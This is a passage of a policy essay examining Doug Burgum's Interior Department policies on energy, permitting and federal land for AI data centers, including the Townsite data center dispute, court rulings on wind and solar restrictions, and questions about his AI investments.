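Wright gave the best evidence against relying on wind and solar. They make up 35 percent of capacity in Texas, he said, but delivered only 8 percent of the power when demand peaked during winter cold spells. In PJM's territory, which includes Washington, wind, solar and batteries together supplied 3 percent at that year's peak. Data centers need power around the clock, including during these peaks.

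Epoch AI makes a similar allowance, counting 100 GW of new gas plants as about 80 GW of dependable supply but 200 GW of solar as only 40 GW for data centers. A gigawatt of gas is worth about four of solar. By this estimate, solar still supplies a good part of AI's growth. American factories could make 55 GW of panels a year by mid-2025, more than installers needed.

A battery that charges at noon and discharges after sunset makes a solar farm useful for several more hours, and US battery capacity grew by roughly 20 GW between 2024 and 2025. Wright dismissed batteries by saying that all those in the country could store five minutes of its power, but they don't have to run the whole country to be useful in the evening. Ostrovsky notes that today's systems run out after a few hours. They can cover a summer evening but would be little use in a week of cold, still weather.

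One of the hosts told Wright that this was an argument about two weeks of the year. Wright replied that those weeks mattered most, because people die when the power fails in a cold spell. Both were right, and the sensible response is to keep gas plants for those two weeks and use cheap solar and wind power for the other fifty. Data centers that can cut their use for a few dozen hours would make this easier. Burgum can prefer gas without blocking other sources of power.

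Blocking it is harmful when the country is building so slowly. The United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage in 2025, according to TechTrenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, about an eighth of what China added in solar and wind alone.

### The Spanish blackout

Burgum's favorite cautionary example about renewable power is the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. On *All-In* a few days later, he said Spain had just celebrated closing its last coal plant and then its first day of fully renewable power. He said the grid then failed because the system "defies physics," and that "you can't run an electrical grid with just intermittent power."

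The official investigation, by a 49-member expert panel, instead blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, sudden losses of generation and gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, which operators adjust to keep voltage steady. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the panel's final report in March 2026. Voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. "There is no single cause," the association's president said, according to Euronews (2026). Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026) summarizes the cause as poor voltage management rather than too much solar power.

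Burgum's explanation does not match what happened in Spain. He described a grid that ran short of power when the weather turned, but Spain's grid collapsed around midday with too much voltage. Spain also still had nuclear plants, so the grid was not running on intermittent power alone.

Solar and wind farms did play a part in the blackout. The panel's earlier factual report recorded sudden losses of more than 2.5 GW at wind, solar and solar-thermal plants, according to Power Peak Digest. The final report adds that many small solar installations switched themselves off when voltage rose, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Burgum's most useful point about Spain was that coal plants help hold voltage steady. A grid with a lot of solar power needs better voltage control, which coal plants can provide, but so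 can other equipment.

### Interior's restrictions on wind and solar

On July 15, 2025, Interior issued a memo requiring approval from Burgum and other top officials for any step that would advance a wind or solar project under federal review. *Interior directive* (Streater, 2025) quotes Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School calling the directive "yet another knife in the back of the transition to clean energy." The memo covered consultations as well as permits, so it also applied to projects on private land that needed some federal input. Another Interior policy restricted projects based on their capacity per acre, which favors compact gas and nuclear plants.

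Eight days after the memo, Wright told the audience at the AI summit that he and Burgum were "not here to tell anyone what to build." He also said he supported solar as long as taxpayers didn't pay for it. That position is consistent with ending subsidies, but not with requiring a cabinet secretary to personally approve an unsubsidized solar farm.

Interior went further with offshore wind, suspending work in late 2025 on projects already under construction. A federal court let Revolution Wind resume in January 2026, and in February a judge threw out a stop-work order on a multibillion-dollar wind farm off New York. That was the fifth court ruling against the administration, according to *Trump's Renewable Energy Crackdown Hits Legal Wall* (2026).

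On April 21, Judge Denise Casper of the federal district court in Massachusetts blocked the sign-off rule and four other policies while a lawsuit by wind and solar developers continued, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration Policies Restricting Wind and Solar Permitting*. Solar Builder's *U.S. court blocks ‘solar slowing’ Department of the Interior memo* quoted her as writing that an agency changing its policy must give at least "a reasoned explanation." Her order protects only members of the groups that sued, according to E&E News' *Judge blocks Trump admin’s actions targeting wind and solar*. The delay itself harmed many of them because they had to start work before federal tax credits expired, CT Mirror reported.

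Critics say these policies plainly contradict the goal of winning the AI race. Kit Kennedy of the Natural Resources Defense Council said the administration was attacking projects that would help meet surging demand for electricity. Interior cited an executive order against "unreliable, foreign-controlled" energy sources as the basis for the memo, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Shifting Winds in Federal Energy Policy*. In May, Burgum defended the rule to a House committee as an internal process to ensure the department complied with the law. He objected to a single judge dictating that process, and the administration called the ruling "absurd" and said it would appeal, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump administration to appeal court ruling against solar and wind crackdown* (2026). He told the committee that the administration rejected the "whole premise" of the decision, Latitude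 Media reported.

His answer does not address the criticism. Every agency has to comply with the law, but Interior added these approvals only for wind and solar while boasting of faster reviews for other projects. The concern about reliability is real and would justify asking developers to add batteries or backup, but Interior required extra approvals instead.

In June 2026 Interior dropped a separate appeal, leaving in place a ruling against the administration's pause on new wind approvals (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*). On June 16 Casper refused to end the developers' lawsuit (Farah, 2026, *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies*).

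The largest known delay for onshore wind has since been at the Pentagon. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Around 400 onshore wind projects await DOD action, official tells court* that about 400 projects were waiting, and that an assistant secretary of defense told a federal court his department lacked the staff to review permits. The Defense Secretary sits on Burgum's council, whose staff try to free projects stuck in this way. Hiring a few more reviewers at the Pentagon might add power sooner than ordering a turbine today.

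## Faster permits, mining and data centers on federal land

Burgum thinks AI companies have plenty of money but slow permits hold back their projects. He thinks pipelines and transmission lines are especially hard to build because they can run for hundreds of miles, and protesters can block them at many points. He saw this happen in North Dakota. When he became governor in December 2016, protesters were camping near the Standing Rock reservation to stop the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Its owner had laid most of the roughly 1,170-mile line and was waiting for federal permission to cross under one reservoir.

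He advises developers to avoid long lines by putting AI factories beside "stranded" gas, which drillers can't sell because no pipeline reaches it. Generators burn the gas on site, the data center uses the electricity, and only data has to leave. Applied Digital did something similar with stranded wind power at Ellendale. A developer that follows this advice doesn't need an interstate pipeline or a grid connection. It still needs two things that Interior can't do much about: an air-pollution permit, usually from the state, and generators, which can take years to arrive.

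### Federal land as a balance sheet

Burgum calls federal land a balance sheet because, in his view, officials in Washington talk about the national debt but seldom about the land, timber, oil and minerals the government owns. He wants the public to earn a better return on them. This way of thinking is more useful for an oil lease than for land that people value as it is. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the Interior agency with about 245 million acres, must by law also provide for grazing, recreation and wildlife. Those uses bring in little money, so land used for them looks like an idle asset on a balance sheet.

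Burgum sums up his critical minerals policy as "map, mine, build," which means surveying what is underground, opening more mines and building the industries that use the minerals. He worries about China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets.

Burgum's example of a slow permit is Resolution Copper, a mine that Rio Tinto and BHP want to dig near Superior, Arizona. He says the application has taken 29 years. He must be counting from around 1995, when the deposit was discovered, because the company didn't file its formal mining plan until 2013. Congress authorized the land swap the mine needs in 2014, and courts were still considering challenges to it in August 2025.

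Even 12 years is a long time, but paperwork accounts for only part of it. The ore lies under Oak Flat, which is sacred to the San Carlos Apache, and the mining method would eventually leave a crater nearly two miles wide. A faster review would not settle whether to allow that. Oak Flat is also in a national forest, which the Agriculture Department manages, so Burgum doesn't control the decision.

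Mining also faces obstacles other than permits. Mountain Pass in California, the country's main rare-earth mine, already had its permits and was producing ore in July 2025, when the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in its owner, MP Materials. The department also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, because cheap Chinese supply can make an American mine unprofitable. In this case the mine lacked money, although Burgum says money is plentiful.

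### Environmental reviews in 14 and 28 days

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it. In April 2025 Interior announced emergency procedures that cut an environmental assessment, the shorter kind of study, to 14 days and a full environmental impact statement to about 28. Interior had said that assessments usually took up to one year and impact statements about two years. The procedures rely on the national energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day in office. They cover oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal, hydropower and critical minerals, but not wind or solar.

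The first project to use them was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, which Interior approved in May 2025 after an 11-day review. This supports Burgum's claim that his department can finish an assessment in under two weeks. But it was an easy case, since a mine already existed there and the new plan would disturb only about three more acres of surface. A new mine on untouched land would raise harder questions. Two weeks also leaves residents little time to find out about a project, let alone comment on it.

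Fifteen states sued over the emergency declaration that same month, arguing that there was no emergency because the country was producing energy at record levels. Burgum would presumably reply that demand from AI is the emergency, but then it makes little sense for the declaration to leave out wind and solar, which also produce electricity.

Interior made broader changes in February 2026, when it overhauled its NEPA rules. The new rules give companies more scope to prepare their own environmental documents, according to *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), advice to energy clients from the law firm Beatty Wozniak.

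### The permitting bill in Congress

Emergency procedures can end with the administration that wrote them, so developers want Congress to change the law. On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act 62 to 33, with 14 Democrats in favor. The bill is meant to shorten federal reviews for mines, oil wells, pipelines, transmission lines and renewable power (Henderson, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House*). Speaker Mike Johnson hoped the House would pass it after Thanksgiving, before Democrats take control of the chamber in January.

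The bill matches Burgum's diagnosis better than his own department's policies do, because it would help power lines and every kind of power plant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Senate Vote on Permitting Bill Marks Turning Point for American Energy* (2026), pressed the House to pass it. Advocates of cutting carbon emissions disagree about the bill because it would also help fossil fuels, according to Canary Media's *Senate OKs permitting bill that would boost clean and dirty energy*. Tribes object that it removes requirements to consult them, as Huntington (2026) reports in *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate*. Consultation matters in places such as Oak Flat, where it is one of the few ways a tribe can influence a project on land it doesn't own.

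The bill would also let the government act against wind farms that already have permits if "public health, interest, or safety" is in jeopardy, according to Heatmap's *How the Trump Administration Turned a Solar Farm Into a Data Center*. The Trump administration, which has already stopped work on half-built wind farms, could read that phrase broadly.

### Executive Order 14318 and the Townsite data center

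Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on July 23, 2025, the day Burgum spoke at the AI summit in Washington. The order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, along with the equipment that supplies them. It names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar.

The order directs the Interior and Energy departments to find sites for data centers and the Environmental Protection Agency to change its rules to speed up permits, according to a Harvard Law Review summary in Field & Stream's *Data Center Approved for Public Land in Nevada*. It also lets the Pentagon lease land on military bases. The Army plans 50-year leases under which the developer takes all the financial risk, an Army spokesperson said in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*.

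The Bureau of Land Management approved its first data center eleven months later. Its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* cites the order and gives the size of the site as 88.5 acres. The site is on federal land within Boulder City, in southern Nevada's Eldorado Valley.

BLM had approved a solar farm there in September 2023. The developer, Townsite Solar 2 of Houston, had not used that permit when it asked in November 2025 to build a data center instead. It was also trying to lease adjacent city land for the data center, but the city's planning commission voted 6 to 1 against it. BLM approved the federal site on June 26, 2026. By July 7 the developer had withdrawn its application to the city, as Solis (2026) reported in *Developer withdraws Boulder City data center, signals move to federal land*.

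BLM used a checklist called a Determination of NEPA Adequacy instead of carrying out a new environmental study. The checklist lets an agency rely on an old study if the new project is essentially the same. BLM reasoned that the data center would use the same land as the earlier project and take about as long to build. According to Heatmap, it added that both projects were "predominantly electrical and solid state in nature" and that the structures would be "visually geometric and less than 30 feet in height," though Heatmap's reporter noted that much of this description would also fit a grocery store.

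Most of the figures below come from the developer's plans, as quoted in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026), which the conservation group filed jointly with the Sierra Club. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.

| | Solar farm (2023) | Data center (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Produces up to 19 MW | Uses 167 MW |
| Batteries | Up to 35 MW | 70 MW |
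| Water for construction | About 25 acre-feet | Over 560 acre-feet |
| Water in operation, per year | 2–3 acre-feet | About 2.2 acre-feet |
| Construction time | 12 months | 18 months |

The estimate for construction water assumes daily use at the planned rate for a full year. Once running, the data center would use little water because its cooling system recirculates the same fluid. The opponents' stronger objection is to the amount of electricity it would need. The data center would draw more than three times Boulder City's peak demand, according to Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*. The developer planned to buy that power on the open market.

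Townsite also works against Burgum's own goal. He says the country is dangerously short of electricity, yet his department replaced a planned solar farm with a data center that needs a lot of power and includes no new generation except emergency backup. Even in full sun, the solar farm would have met only about a ninth of the data center's demand. The data center does give AI companies a place to put their chips, if the regional grid has power to spare.

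Boulder City officials complained that BLM never consulted them. "We didn't have a chance to say yes," Mayor Joe Hardy said, according to The Nevada Independent. In Nevada Public Radio's *Nevada city dubs itself a test case for data centers* (2026), City Attorney Brittany Walker called the city's opposition a test case against federal overreach. Federal finances would improve partly at the city's expense. The city stood to lose an estimated $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes that the project would have paid on city land. Officials said the city would still have to pay up front for water and sewer connections and maintain the roads.

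In late July the city and the conservation groups appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges inside Burgum's department. On September 1 the board halted construction while it considered the appeals. It found that BLM had probably broken the law by treating the two projects as "substantially the same," according to *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026). Judge David Gunter noted that no BLM document had analyzed the environmental harms of a data center. Beatty Wozniak reported that BLM had also described both construction periods as "12 to 18 months," which the board said hid a 50 percent increase.

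The shortcut probably delayed the developer. Interior's emergency procedures don't cover data centers, but if BLM had worked at the speed Burgum advertises, it could have written a new assessment by mid-July. Instead, the developer had a permit it could not use. Beatty Wozniak advised investors to allow 12 to 24 months for such appeals and to consult local governments early, whether or not federal law overrides local zoning.

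The ruling may only delay the project. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, told the Boulder City Review that BLM could add to its assessment, take comments and approve the data center again, because courts usually defer to the agency. In May 2025 the Supreme Court had told judges to defer even more to agencies on environmental reviews. By November the appeals board had sent Townsite back to BLM for further review, and the project was still in dispute on December 2, when LEX 18 published *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

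BLM was reviewing about 15 data centers and 17 related infrastructure projects in six western states in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Burgum AI Investments and Data Centers on Public Land* (2026), which summarizes ProPublica's reporting. At least two of the data centers would have their own gas plants, as Burgum recommends, which would avoid Townsite's biggest flaw. Another developer dropped a plan to replace a solar project on federal land with a data center and a gas plant, according to the Center for Western Priorities' *Energy developer backs off plans to build data center on federal land* (2026). The developer is pursuing a different 500 MW solar project in Nevada.

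### How much federal land could hold data centers

The US Geological Survey, Interior's science agency, published its study of possible data center sites in July 2026. *Colocating artificial intelligence data centers with energy infrastructure on Federal public lands* (Whipple, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) combined a research review with a mapping analysis. It found at least 91.3 million acres of Interior land that could host data centers, an area about the size of Montana.

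This kind of map can rule out unsuitable land, but it can't show whether a utility has power to sell at a particular site or whether the neighbors would accept a data center. Townsite illustrates both problems. The 91.3 million acres are best read as the area where developers could start looking.

The study's large total also suggests that AI companies are not short of land. Townsite would fit 167 MW on 88.5 acres. At that density, the 50 GW that Anthropic expects American AI to need by 2028 would take up about 26,500 acres, or 0.03 percent of the land in the study. Power plants, especially solar farms, would need more room, but companies had built every earlier American AI data center without BLM land. Federal land will help most where it is beside gas or a strong transmission line.

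"Whoever controls the manufacture of intelligence is going to control the world," Burgum said in 2025, according to *Data Center Doug wants to "manufacture intelligence" on your public lands* (Groetzinger, 2026), a critical collection of his remarks from the Center for Western Priorities. If he is right, giving up a few thousand acres of desert for data centers is a small sacrifice. But the same acreage is available on private land, where local governments have more say.

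### Local opposition and who pays for the power

In the November 2026 elections, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, the site of Applied Digital's newest AI center in the state, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). In Nevada, a legislative committee had already agreed to draft a bill to consider a statewide pause on data centers.

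Burgum has blamed opposition to data centers on foreign "dark money," meaning political spending by undisclosed donors. Power the Future, a group that campaigns for fossil fuels, made a related argument in a letter to lawmakers that named the Sierra Club and other nonprofits that oppose data centers. Fox News reported that three funds had received over $13 million from environmental donors, but said it was unclear whether the donors meant the money for fighting data centers, so the donations are weak evidence for Burgum's claim.

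National groups take part in these fights, and the Sierra Club joined the Townsite appeal. But Boulder City's planning commission had already rejected the project, and the city council voted unanimously to file its own appeal. Dark money also supports the other side. Build American AI, a group tied to the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026). That is nearly four times the sum in the Fox report.

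Higher electricity bills are a simpler explanation for much of the opposition. The administration's answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promise that households won't pay for AI's power supply. Cabinet officials promoted it with utilities and developers in July 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and a company that signs it doesn't control how regulators divide the cost of a new transmission line among a utility's customers. In Williston, other customers paid for the extra lines that Atlas Power needed.

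The Senate's permitting bill goes further, with rules meant to keep those costs off household bills. Days before the vote, senators added an exemption for facilities that provide "Internet access" or "information services." Some people in Washington feared it would weaken the protection, but Heatmap called it "the data center loophole that wasn't." A binding rule would also suit Burgum's purposes. AI companies could afford to pay the full cost because power is cheap compared with chips, and their neighbors would have one less reason to vote against them.

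### Burgum's investments in AI companies

Burgum has a financial interest in the industry he is helping. He holds much of his wealth in Arthur Ventures, the venture-capital firm he co-founded, according to *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026), a ProPublica investigation. It cites an estimate by Save Our Parks, a public-lands advocacy group, that between $18.1 million and $64.4 million of that wealth is in AI companies. The group identified AI companies by their marketing materials. The range is wide because federal disclosure forms ask for brackets rather than exact values.

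That method could make the total too high. Many software companies now advertise AI features, and they don't necessarily profit when a data center opens in Nevada, though they do benefit if more data centers make AI cheaper. Bot Mutiny reports that Burgum also made between $2.5 million and $15.1 million in capital gains in 2025 by selling stakes in AI companies. His ethics agreement required him to resign his positions at Arthur Ventures but let him keep his financial interests there.

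The Interior Department said Burgum "has met his federal ethics and financial disclosure obligations" and denied that his investments drive his decisions. Ethics lawyers told ProPublica that his holdings appear acceptable under the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which sets a high burden of proof. But Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, said officials are supposed to avoid even the appearance of a conflict under separate rules. Richard Painter, who was George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, said the Bush administration would have made Burgum recuse himself.

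The disclosures don't show that Burgum favors data centers because of his investments. He was recruiting data centers to North Dakota years before he joined the cabinet, though he was investing in AI then too. The appearance of a conflict is still a problem when his department overrides a town's objections. Recusal would be awkward because he chairs a council that exists to speed up energy projects. Selling the investments would be better, though stakes in private companies take time to sell.
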